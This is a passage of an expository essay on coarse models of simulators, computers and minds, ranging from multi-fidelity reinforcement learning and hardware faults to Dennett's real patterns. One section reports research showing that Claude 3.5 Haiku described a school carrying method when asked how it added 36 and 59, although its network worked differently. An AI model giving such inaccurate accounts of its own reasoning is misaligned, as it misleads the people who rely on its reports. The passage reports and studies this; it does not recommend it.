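Adding the discrepancy makes predictions reliable within the range of the data, and more observations improve them. But it doesn't reveal the true slope, because any slope can fit the data perfectly with the right discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, the method's predictions approach the real response as data accumulate, even though its estimates of the settings can be unreasonable.

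Predictions outside the observed range remain a problem. Observations of efforts up to 4 contain no direct information about the discrepancy at much higher efforts, so the method relies on the simulator there. An engineer who knows that friction losses start at zero and grow with effort can help by building that knowledge into the starting distribution. In a study of the same machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true slope only when they included such realistic assumptions.

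The robot can use the same method between levels by treating the simulator's time as the map's time plus a correction that depends on the load. After a few dozen simulated trips, it could correct the map directly, but only for loads similar to those it had simulated.

### Moving up and down a chain of simulators

The discrepancy method uses data that has already been collected. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, Cutler, Walsh and How (2014) instead let a learning agent decide at which level to collect data. The agent has a chain of simulators with the real world at the top, and each level is more accurate than the one below it but takes more resources to use.

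The chain has to be optimistic. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the value of an action at the higher level must not exceed its value at the lower one by more than a known margin β:

$$Q^*_{\text{higher}}(s,a) \le Q^*_{\text{lower}}(s,a) + \beta.$$

The agent can then use the lower level to rule out actions. If an action looks bad there even after adding β, the agent never tries it at the higher level. An action that looks good at the lower level may still turn out badly, so the agent has to test it.

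The agent starts at the lowest level and moves up once it has a good plan and no longer meets unfamiliar situations. What it learns at a higher level replaces the corresponding part of the models below. If it then wants to try an action it hasn't explored well enough one level down, it goes back down and plans again with the corrected model.

For example, an agent planning in a toy car's simulator may choose fast, tight turns that make the real car spin. The agent records the spin in the simulator, then searches there for the best plan that avoids spinning. This takes fewer real trials than searching on the track.

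Cutler and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a made-up problem with five actions and three levels. The two actions that are best in the middle simulator are poor at the top level. Their method needed 60 trials at the top level, compared with 80 for a method that only moves upward and 100 for one without simulators.

They also tested the method on a real toy car, with one simulator that assumed perfect driving and another that included wheel slip. When the car chose its speed and turning radius separately for each stretch of track, the method needed 35 per cent fewer real-world samples than one-way transfer. Both reached lap times of just under 3.7 seconds. These figures are averages over only three runs.

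Here, evidence from a higher level always overrides evidence from a lower one, which is sensible when the top level is the real world. The optimism requirement is riskier. The robot's route map satisfies it for heavy loads, because ignoring the load makes trips look faster than they are. But if the map wrongly marks the ramp as closed, the robot will never try the ramp. A larger β would protect against such mistakes but would also rule out fewer bad routes.

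More recent work uses the coarse simulator to reduce noise instead of ruling out actions. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) presents a method for estimating which changes to an agent's policy would increase its reward. Much like multilevel Monte Carlo, it combines a little data from the target environment with a lot from a simulator that takes little compute to run. Suppose a few real trips suggest that a change helps, but matching trips in the simulator also did better than the simulator's long-run average. The real trips were probably lucky, so the method lowers its estimate of the benefit.

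### Choosing by uncertainty

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that animals choose between two ways of valuing an action. An animal can work through the action's likely consequences with a model of the world, or it can look up a value learned from past rewards. Looking up the value is quick, but the value doesn't record what the reward was. In this theory, the brain estimates how uncertain each value is and acts on the more certain one.

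Planning makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain at first. But each step of a long calculation adds some error that practice can't remove, while the stored values behind habits become more reliable with repetition. An agent should therefore shift from planning to habit as it gains experience.

This accounts for a well-known result with rats. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. A moderately trained rat then presses less, but a rat trained for a long time often keeps pressing, as if it were using a value stored when the food was still appealing.

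Later evidence is mixed. In 2014 Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty reported that activity in two regions at the front of the human brain tracked how reliable each system's predictions were, which supports the theory. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to strengthen people's habits. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found in 2017 that people planned more when the rewards were larger, but only when planning earned more than not planning. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain that, so people probably also weigh the benefit of planning against the effort it takes.

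The robot could apply a similar rule by recording each model's errors for every type of load and using the model that has done better on that type. It would trust the map for gloves and the simulator for racks. The rule takes little computation, but it discards the information in the less certain model and needs a record that covers the current case.

### Conflicts with an unfinished calculation

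Sometimes the robot has to act before the simulator finishes. The robot then needs a probability for a mathematical fact, namely what the program will output. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, as the first section explained.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns such probabilities as prices in a betting market. A ticket for the claim "this simulation ends with the rack on its side" pays 1 if the claim is true. The traders are programs that look for mispriced claims. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

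Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this condition that the prices settle over time and become consistent with one another. They also prove that the prices come to reflect patterns in calculations before those calculations are finished. If a fifth of a long series of simulations end with a tipped rack, and no quick program can predict which ones, the price for an unfinished simulation approaches 0.2.

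The route map could act as a trader. If it reliably predicted the simulator's output, it would make money and move the prices towards its forecasts. The robot could then use the map's forecast until the simulator's result arrived, weighting it by how accurate such forecasts had been before.

These guarantees apply only in the long run and don't cover how good the prices are on any particular day. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. It covers only claims that a calculation could settle, such as whether the simulator's output will be 14 minutes, and not whether the real trip will take 14 minutes, because that also depends on the simulator's discrepancy.

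### What no method covers

All of these methods need an estimate of how wrong a model might be, which usually comes from past errors or from the model itself. Neither source reveals an omission that has never mattered before. Kelvin gave an explicit range for the Earth's age, while Ramsay would not set any limit, so a rule that favours the smaller stated uncertainty would have selected Kelvin's estimate. Perry corrected Kelvin's model by thinking of a mechanism it lacked, which none of these methods can do.

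They also don't tell an agent which check to run first. To work out how useful each check would be, the robot would need probabilities for the causes in the table. It can estimate these from past conflicts of the same kind, but a serious conflict may be the first of its kind.

Averaging also can't resolve some conflicts. If the map marks the ramp as passable and the simulator shows the rack tipping over, no compromise between the two describes a possible trip. The robot can assign a probability to tipping, but if it can't justify a number, it may do better to look for an action that is acceptable under both models. It could carry the paint along the long aisle and later test the ramp with a rack of the same height and weight that holds nothing breakable. This takes extra time and requires a safe alternative.

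## How should an agent model the computer it runs on?

The warehouse robot's third model, the list of its own routines and their running times, leaves out the processor, the memory chips and the electricity in them. It is therefore a coarse model of a physical machine, and it can fail when something it omits starts to matter.

### From voltage to program

Engineers build computers in layers. Each layer provides guarantees that people working on the layer above can rely on without knowing how the lower layer works.

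| Layer | What it works with | What the layer above can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, made of transistors | Voltages | Every settled voltage counts as 0 or 1, and a gate's inputs determine its output |
| Clocked circuits | Bits stored between ticks of a clock | The stored bits and the inputs determine the bits after the next tick |
| Instruction set | Operations such as "add these two numbers" | Each instruction has the effect that the manual describes |
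| Operating system | Programs and files | No program can alter another program's memory |
| Programming language | Variables and functions | A variable declared as a number always holds a number |

The first two layers show how designers create closure. In a circuit that runs at 1 volt, anything below 0.3 volts might count as 0 and anything above 0.7 as 1. A gate gives the same output for inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, so small disturbances die out instead of building up. Voltages pass through the middle range while they change, but the clock gives them time to settle before the next step.

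These guarantees mostly concern results, not time. Suppose the robot's processor gets hot and halves its speed to cool down. Every calculation still gives the right answer, but the check of the ramp now takes 16 seconds instead of 8. The ramp route now takes 56 seconds including the check, one second longer than the long aisle. Because the robot relies on its list of routines, it chooses the slower route, even though every layer has worked as designed.

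### Leaky abstractions

The usual name for this kind of failure is a "leaky abstraction", from Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002). An abstraction leaks when its users have to deal with details it was supposed to hide. Spolsky's main example is TCP, which delivers web pages and email reliably over the internet. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose messages, damage them or deliver them out of order. TCP checks what arrives and requests missing pieces again, so its users can normally ignore IP. But they still notice when a cut cable stops data from arriving or an overloaded network slows it down.

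Spolsky's law is that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." He supports it with examples, not a proof, and some coarse models are exact, such as the count of molecules in the Ehrenfest model. But that count is exact relative to another mathematical model, while TCP runs on physical cables, which can fail.

Spolsky treats slowness as a leak even though TCP doesn't guarantee any particular speed. It is more useful for an agent to define a leak more narrowly, as happening only when detail left out of a coarse model changes something the model is meant to predict. An overloaded network is then a leak for a model that predicts when a message will arrive, but not for one that predicts only whether it will.

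He also argues that abstractions save people time when they work but not when they learn, because repairing a leak requires knowing the layer below. A robot that has only its list of routines can notice that a check took 16 seconds instead of 8, but it can't work out why.

### Circuits that used what the diagram left out

A chip's digital description is accurate partly because designers avoid circuit arrangements that would violate it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment in which a computer searched for a circuit without ruling out such arrangements.

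He used a chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using at most 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because a cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. The search began with 50 random designs. It tested each on the real chip, then bred new designs from the better ones, adding random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two outputs.

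To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and left them fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of those had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Méloux and colleagues test causal models in a similar way, also changing variables that the coarse model leaves out.

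The circuit depended on the conditions it had evolved in. During the search, the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C. At 23.5°C and at 43°C, the circuit began to make mistakes. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. The search then found a perfect design for the new position within another 100 generations.

Human designers avoid such surprises by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson's search scored only the output, so nothing steered it towards circuits that fit the digital description.

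*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes evolved circuits that relied on things outside the circuit. Bird and Layzell tried to evolve ten-transistor circuits that oscillate 25,000 times a second, and half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily because they amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. Some of the working oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. Circuits from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in.

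A more detailed model didn't always help. When the researchers simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

A robot that improved its own routines by trial and error could come to depend on one processor's quirks in the same way. Its list of routines would not show this dependence, which might go unnoticed until somebody replaced the board.

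### Memory that changes by itself

Ordinary computers follow their designers' restrictions, but their parts can fail. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, so that a program reads back a different value from the one it stored. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) investigated what a flipped bit can do to Java. Java's type rules prevent an untrusted program from reading or changing trusted programs' private data. Researchers had proved the rules sound, so no program that passes type checking should get round them.

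Proofs that a program is safe assume that the computer carries out its instructions correctly. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed a safety check but could use almost any error in its memory to take control of the system. A single flipped bit in its data was enough about 70 per cent of the time. The safety proof was still valid, but this assumption was false for the physical machine. Error-correcting memory offers some protection, but cheap computers of the time usually lacked it.

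In 2014 another group showed that a program can cause such errors. The cells in a memory chip are so close together that heavy use of one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. One program can therefore change another's data, which the operating system is supposed to guarantee can't happen. An agent can't infer this danger from the program-level description, which doesn't record which data are physical neighbours. Manufacturers added protections, but in 2025 researchers still reported flipped bits in DDR5, a recent generation of main memory, and in the memory of a graphics card.

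### Chips that miscalculate

Processors can also get a calculation wrong without stopping. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a program finishes normally but hardware errors have changed its output. Facebook began investigating it in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of affected processors. Radiation causes some such errors at random, but the errors Facebook found came from the processors themselves and were repeatable.

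*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, estimates that about 5,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, compared with an industry target of 500 or fewer. About 1,000 in every million corrupt data silently. In tests of known bad processors, the median rate was about one wrong output every 50 days of continuous testing (820,000 per billion hours). The rate for machine learning chips was similar.

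These rates matter most when thousands of chips share one calculation, as in training a large language model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Meta that silent corruption interrupted the training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's count roughly fits the rates for single chips. Meta used about 16,000 chips, so we would expect 16 bad ones. At the median rate for machine-learning chips, those would make about 19 errors in 54 days. The number of interruptions would be lower because testing removes some bad chips beforehand and some errors go unnoticed.

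Ma and colleagues also ran identical training on 15 machines known to corrupt data and on healthy ones. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. In a single training step, they changed the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) by at most about 5 per cent of its size. The loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, stayed similar, but the model's weights gradually moved away from those of the model on the healthy machine, which an engineer watching only the loss would have missed. When the researchers trained an existing model further, the loss jumped on some bad machines, sometimes ruining the model's weights.

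### Eighty answers to one question

An abstraction can leak even when no part is faulty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a thousand runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

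The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, 0.1 is too small to register when a computer adds it to 10²⁰:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

A server processes several people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

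The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But each user sees only their own request. The user's coarse model, in which the question and the language model determine the answer, isn't closed, because it leaves out how busy the server is, which also affects the answer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is greater in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

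Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the order of addition independent of the batch size. All thousand answers were then identical. The fix slows the server. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, builds on this work.

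### A ceiling on certainty

Hardware faults limit how sure an agent can be of what its own program will do. Suppose, as a made-up rate, that a computer has one fault per 10¹⁵ operations, and that a simulation takes 10¹² operations. The probability of at least one fault is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-15})^{10^{12}} \approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1 per cent. If every fault spoils the result, the robot can be at most 99.9 per cent sure that the simulation will give the output its code implies, even if it has a proof of what that output is. If only one fault in ten affects the result, the limit is 99.99 per cent. Longer calculations have lower limits. With 10¹⁵ operations, the probability of a fault is 63 per cent.

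Rechecking the proof doesn't raise the limit, because the uncertainty is about the machine that runs the program. If the robot checks the proof itself, it has to use that same machine.

Most processors almost never err, while a few do so repeatedly, so this calculation is wrong to assume that faults are spread evenly. It's hard for the robot to find out which kind of processor it has. At Google's median rate of one wrong output in about 1,200 hours, a ten-minute self-test would expose a bad processor only about once in 7,000 attempts.

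### Error correction and redundancy

One repair is to store extra bits. Suppose we write four bits in a two-by-two square and add a check bit to each row and column to make its number of 1s even. If one of the four bits flips, one row and one column become odd, and the flipped bit is where they cross. Larger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. Computer memory commonly uses eight for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single flip and detect any two.

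An error-correcting code is a coarse-graining map designed to absorb faults. Each correct pattern and all the patterns one bit flip away from it count as the same word, so a single flip changes the fine state of the memory but not its coarse state.

These codes protect stored data much better than they protect calculations. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* notes that the parts of a processor that calculate have very little error correction. Another repair is to repeat the calculation. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third run can correct the error by majority vote. If each run goes wrong independently with probability 0.001, the probability that at least two of the three go wrong is about 3 in a million.

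However, a defective chip tends to repeat its mistakes, so three runs on the same chip may agree on a wrong answer. The runs should use different chips, though they will still share any mistake in the program. Mitra and colleagues note that systems that lives depend on often use this kind of redundancy, but that it takes too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary computers.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect training that require less computation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that checks each update to a model for signs of corruption and repeats the latest training step if it finds any. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect the most sensitive calculations, which adds between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. In the forward pass,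 where the model makes its predictions, faults did lasting damage when they affected the numbers that determine how much each token attends to the others. Both groups inserted artificial faults into fairly small models, and Ma and colleagues warn that simulated faults may differ from real ones.

All these repairs make a machine behave more like its coarse description. An agent can also improve the description, but it can record only a limited amount about itself.

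### What a self-model can hold

A program can easily contain its own text. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. A robot with eight gigabytes of memory has plenty of room for a copy of its two-megabyte program, but it can't fit a full record of its current state into only part of that memory. By the counting argument from the first section, such a record has fewer possible values than the memory has states, so some different states must share a record. Compression can shorten the records for some states, but not for all. A fractal can contain exact small copies of itself only because it has infinitely many parts.

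The robot would also run out of time if it tried to predict its next decision by simulating itself exactly, because the simulated robot would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end. No cleverer method could predict every decision either. If the robot's program reads a prediction of whether it will turn left or right and then does the opposite, the prediction will be wrong either way.

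An agent's self-model must therefore leave things out, but what it leaves out can change with the question. Wentworth, who co-wrote the work on natural latents, suggests a self-model that refers to itself, as a quine does, and that the agent expands only where a question requires it, which programmers call lazy evaluation. To estimate how long checking the ramp will take, the robot could expand "simulate the curve" into 2,000 steps of 4 milliseconds each and stop there, because what happens inside a step doesn't affect the answer.

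Other questions don't have such a stopping point. To find out which route it will choose, the robot would have to expand its decision routine, which uses the self-model, which contains the decision routine. Wentworth considers it unresolved which questions such a model can answer, and how quickly. He expects that many questions about the best action can be answered efficiently, but says it is unclear how to make the method both correct and certain to finish.

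The robot could avoid the problem by treating itself as a black box and recording only what it does in each situation. Wentworth objects that the robot could not then use evidence about its own workings. If a technician told the robot that its processor was overheating, a black-box model could not represent the overheating, even though it explains why the check took 16 seconds.

### Known code, unknown hardware

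An agent that knows its own program well may run into trouble when it compares actions. Suppose the robot has proved that it will take the long aisle. To find out how likely the rack is to tip if it takes the ramp, it might calculate

$$P(\text{tip} \mid \text{ramp}) = \frac{P(\text{tip and ramp})}{P(\text{ramp})}.$$

Both probabilities on the right are zero, so the calculation has no answer.

Some people reply that an agent can never know its hardware perfectly, even if it knows its source code perfectly. A fault could always send the robot up the ramp, so the probability of taking the ramp is never exactly zero, and the division is defined.

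The reply is right that the robot shouldn't be certain. It shouldn't be certain of its source code either, because it reads the code from memory that may contain flipped bits. But the calculation now can use the risk of going up the ramp because of a fault, when it should use the risk of choosing the ramp normally. Suppose the rack tips on 2 per cent of trips when the robot chooses the ramp normally, but a fault that sends it up the ramp usually upsets its steering too, so the rack tips on 90 per cent of those trips. If the robot could end up on the ramp only through a fault, the formula would give a risk of 90 per cent, and the robot would avoid the ramp even though choosing it normally is fairly safe.

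The robot needs to treat its choice as an intervention. It sets the choice to "ramp" in its causal model and leaves the equations for its steering unchanged, which gives 2 per cent. This works even if the robot is certain to choose the long aisle. However, the self-model must contain a separate variable for the choice, and when the choice is itself a long calculation, it isn't obvious how to separate it from the rest of the agent's computation. How an embedded agent should reason about actions it won't take is one of the open problems that Demski and Garrabrant list.

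### A model that misdescribed its arithmetic

A self-model can also be wrong when nothing has malfunctioned. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced the calculation through a simplified stand-in for the network, then tested their account by changing parts of the network itself. One path roughly estimated the sum, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5, and carrying the 1.

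According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to describe addition separately. Its training rewarded correct sums, which led to one method, and its training text contained people's explanations, which describe another. The school method is a correct coarse description of what the model achieves, since both methods give 95. But as an account of how the model works, it falsely implies that some part of the network holds the carried 1, and that changing this part would change the tens digit.

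Later research suggests that language models have limited access to their own internal states. In October 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and rarely reported one when researchers had inserted nothing. In November another group trained language models to describe their own internal workings, using results from other methods of analysis as the correct answers. A model usually learned to describe itself better than another model could describe it.

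These results don't show that a model's account of its own reasoning is reliable. Models usually failed to detect the inserted concepts, and the trained models had to learn from outside measurements. An agent that needs to know how it reached a decision would do better to keep a record while deciding than to construct an explanation afterwards.

### Choosing a self-description

No single self-description suits every decision the robot has to make.

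| Decision | What the robot needs to know about itself |
|---|---|
| Which route to take | How fast it drives with this load |
| Whether there is time for a simulation | The running time of each routine, and how hot and busy the processor is |
| Whether a change to its program could break the speed limit | Its source code |
| Whether to move a routine to a new processor | How both processors round numbers, and how fast they are |
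| Whether to believe an astonishing result | How often this machine makes errors |
| How to explain an earlier choice | A record of what it computed at the time |

For most trips, the robot can ignore its hardware. Suppose the simulator predicts that the rack will stay upright. There may be a 2 per cent chance that the simulator's figure for the floor's slipperiness is wrong enough to change the result, and a 0.1 per cent chance that a hardware fault has spoiled the run. Running the simulation again on another processor would check only for the hardware fault, which is the smaller risk, so the robot should measure the floor's slipperiness first.

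A hardware fault becomes a more plausible explanation when a result is very unlikely to be true. Suppose the route planner returns a time of 0.2 seconds for a trip across the building. If the chance that this is right is one in a billion, and the chance of a fault that produces such a number is one in a million, a fault is a thousand times more likely than a correct result. A mistake in the program could also explain it. The robot can run the same routine on a different processor, and if the answer is 50 seconds, it should test the first processor before relying on it again.

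## Are beliefs, goals and other high-level patterns real?

A technician who took the warehouse robot apart would find chips, wires and motors, but no part that is its goal of reaching bay 9. Yet anyone who knows the goal can predict that the robot will go round a blocked aisle. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of what it means to say that someone has a belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides that observers can often guess. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's own position lies between the two and starts from the ways we predict what things will do.

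### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose we are playing against a chess computer and want to predict its next move. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances.

| Stance | What we assume | What we can ignore | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The laws of physics and the state of every part that matters | Nothing that affects the move | We lack the data or the time |
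| Design | The computer runs its program correctly | Voltages and materials | A part breaks or overheats |
| Intentional | The computer knows the position and wants to win | The program | The program plays badly |

From the intentional stance, we look for the best move ourselves and expect the computer to make it. Dennett reckons this usually rules out about nine-tenths of the legal moves, so if there are 30, about three remain. If the computer keeps giving away its queen, we have to drop to the design stance and read its program. If the program is sound, we have to drop again and examine the chips.

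When the stances conflict, Dennett gives priority to the physical stance, then to the design stance, but he adds that the extra computation is usually impractical. His ranking, like Yudkowsky's claim about the quark model, assumes that the physical description is correct and complete.

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

The intentional stance works only if behaviour has some order to exploit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a test for whether that order is real. He prints several frames of 900 dots, each made by a program that draws black and white bars ten dots wide and then adds noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but a shorter description states the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions.

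For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. Giving a frame a short name such as "F" doesn't count, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names as long as the lists. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions, plus a few for the rule. If 25 per cent are wrong, it needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. At 50 per cent it needs all 900, so the rule saves nothing and there is no longer a pattern.

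His main example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a shape made of five black cells. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, so we can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along. Working this out cell by cell takes 40,000 updates, even if we track only a ten-by-ten patch that follows the glider. No cell ever moves, so motion exists only in the coarse description. That description has closure as long as nothing gets in the glider's way, but stray debris can destroy a glider, which is a leak.

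Gliders and similar shapes in the Game of Life can form a working computer, and such a computer could play chess. An observer who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its moves from the intentional stance, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) regard the structures of linguistic theory as real patterns, in people and in language models. They report an objection by Nefdt and Ladyman that complex patterns in the Game of Life arise from simple rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put a tidy theory on top of a messy mechanism such as the brain. They reply that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there may be no particular item in the head for that belief, but attributing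 it to them still helps predict what they would say.

### Two observers and the same data

Several descriptions of the same data can each be shorter than a full list of the data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown uses a more complicated rule that captures some order in what Jones calls noise, and he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

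Suppose Jones is wrong 33 per cent of the time and Brown 5 per cent, and each places even bets of one point. Jones gains 34 points per hundred bets and Brown gains 90. But if Jones's rule is quick enough to let him place three times as many bets, he gains 102 points in the time Brown gains 90. Both have found a real pattern, and which one is more useful depends on how much harm errors do and how much time or effort the calculations take.

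Brown's rule is at least more accurate. In a harder case, Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They agree on most predictions. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which beliefs Ella really has, even if the two interpretations disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. A neuroscientist with enough detail might have predicted what she did, but only by abandoning the intentional stance.

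Dennett shows that such a tie is possible, not that it is common. New situations would often separate the two interpretations, as he accepts.

### Does a pattern need an observer?

John Haugeland objected in 1993 that Dennett uses "pattern" to mean both an orderly arrangement, which may exist unnoticed, and something a suitable observer can recognise. If recognition is essential, patterns seem to be real only relative to an observer, and we need some standard for when the observer is mistaken.

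A short description is also not enough by itself to show that a pattern is real. If a fair coin lands heads twenty times, "all heads" describes the record briefly but doesn't help predict the next toss. As the philosopher James McAllister notes, Dennett proposed projectability as a test as well as economy of description. A projectable pattern also holds in data that weren't used to find it. Dennett's example of a failure is astrology, where people make money by selling the patterns but never by betting on them.

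In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that a pattern is real if it carries information that other real patterns don't supply and a physically possible observer could use it to make predictions, even if no such observer exists. Which real patterns are worth tracking still depends on an agent's purposes, just as the choice between two accurate maps does.

How short a description can be also depends on what it has to reproduce. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, points out that random data are easy to compress if we want to reproduce only their statistics. For example, we can model a coin toss by tossing another coin. The review recommends minimal predictive models, like the ε-machine, for finding such patterns.

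### Does physics leave a goal anything to do?

A pattern could be real and still have no effects. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that this threatens mental states in general. His exclusion argument, applied to the robot's decision to turn left, has four steps:

1. The decision depends entirely on the physical state of the robot's chips.
2. That physical state is enough to make the wheels turn left.
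3. If one thing is enough to cause an effect, nothing else causes it too, unless the effect has two independent causes, like a window hit by two stones at once.
4. The decision and the chips are not independent in that way. The decision therefore causes nothing, unless it is identical to the physical state.

Dennett rejects the conclusion that beliefs have no causal powers. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. He says that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has thereby found a causal power. But prediction alone doesn't establish causation, since the warehouse clock predicted clear aisles without causing them. The sign's meaning passes a stricter test, because if a restaurant owner changed the wording, the number of customers would change.

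Christian List and Peter Menzies answered Kim in 2009 by denying that step 3 holds in general. On their account, a cause makes a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause is present and wouldn't occur if it were absent. If one electron in the robot's chips had been somewhere else, the exact physical state would have been absent, but the robot would still have decided to turn left and the wheels would still have turned. The decision therefore counts as a cause of the turn and the exact state doesn't, so in this case the high-level cause excludes the low-level one.

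Which level contains the difference-maker depends on the effect, so it is an empirical question. The wheels turn left however the chips carry out the decision, but the heat the chips give off may depend on the physical details.

Interventionists such as James Woodward reach a similar conclusion by asking whether changing the decision would change the movement. Michael Baumgartner objected that a proper test must hold the other causes fixed, and nobody can change the decision while keeping every chip in the same state. Woodward replied that we should hold fixed only variables that can vary separately from the one we are changing. For example, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the total value of two coins changed while both coins stayed the same.

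Kim wanted to know what produces an effect, and he could say that making a difference to the effect isn't enough to count as producing it. But an agent choosing an action needs to know what would make a difference, and tests of causal abstraction check this.

### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel makes a stronger claim, that a coarse description can have more causal power than the fine one beneath it. In 2013 he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi measured causal power by effective information. We set the system to each of its states equally often and measure how much the chosen state reveals about the next one:

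$$EI = I(X_t;\, X_{t+1}), \qquad X_t \text{ set uniformly at random}.$$

One example is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it never moves. Its effective information is about 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven states into one gives a coarse system with two states. This system always stays in its current state, so its effective information is 1 bit.

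The gain comes from changing the interventions. Setting the two coarse states equally often puts the system in the eighth fine state half the time, instead of one time in eight. If we set the fine states in the same proportions, the fine model also scores 1 bit. A coarse-graining map can discard information but not add it, so the coarse model can't score higher than the fine model for the same set of interventions.

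In a different criticism, published in 2022, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee showed that Hoel's method can merge states with different effects, which makes it unclear what an intervention on the coarse variable would do. In an invented example, the robot never gets stuck in a clear aisle, gets stuck behind a crate 90 per cent of the time, and always gets stuck behind a pallet. Knowing whether the aisle is clear, has a crate in it or has a pallet in it gives 0.79 bits of effective information about whether the robot gets stuck. Merging crate and pallet into "blocked" raises this to 0.86, even though the effect of blocking the aisle now depends on which object blocks it. Raising total cholesterol had the same ambiguity. Eberhardt and Lee also found that dropping a variable before coarse-graining can give a different model from dropping it afterwards.

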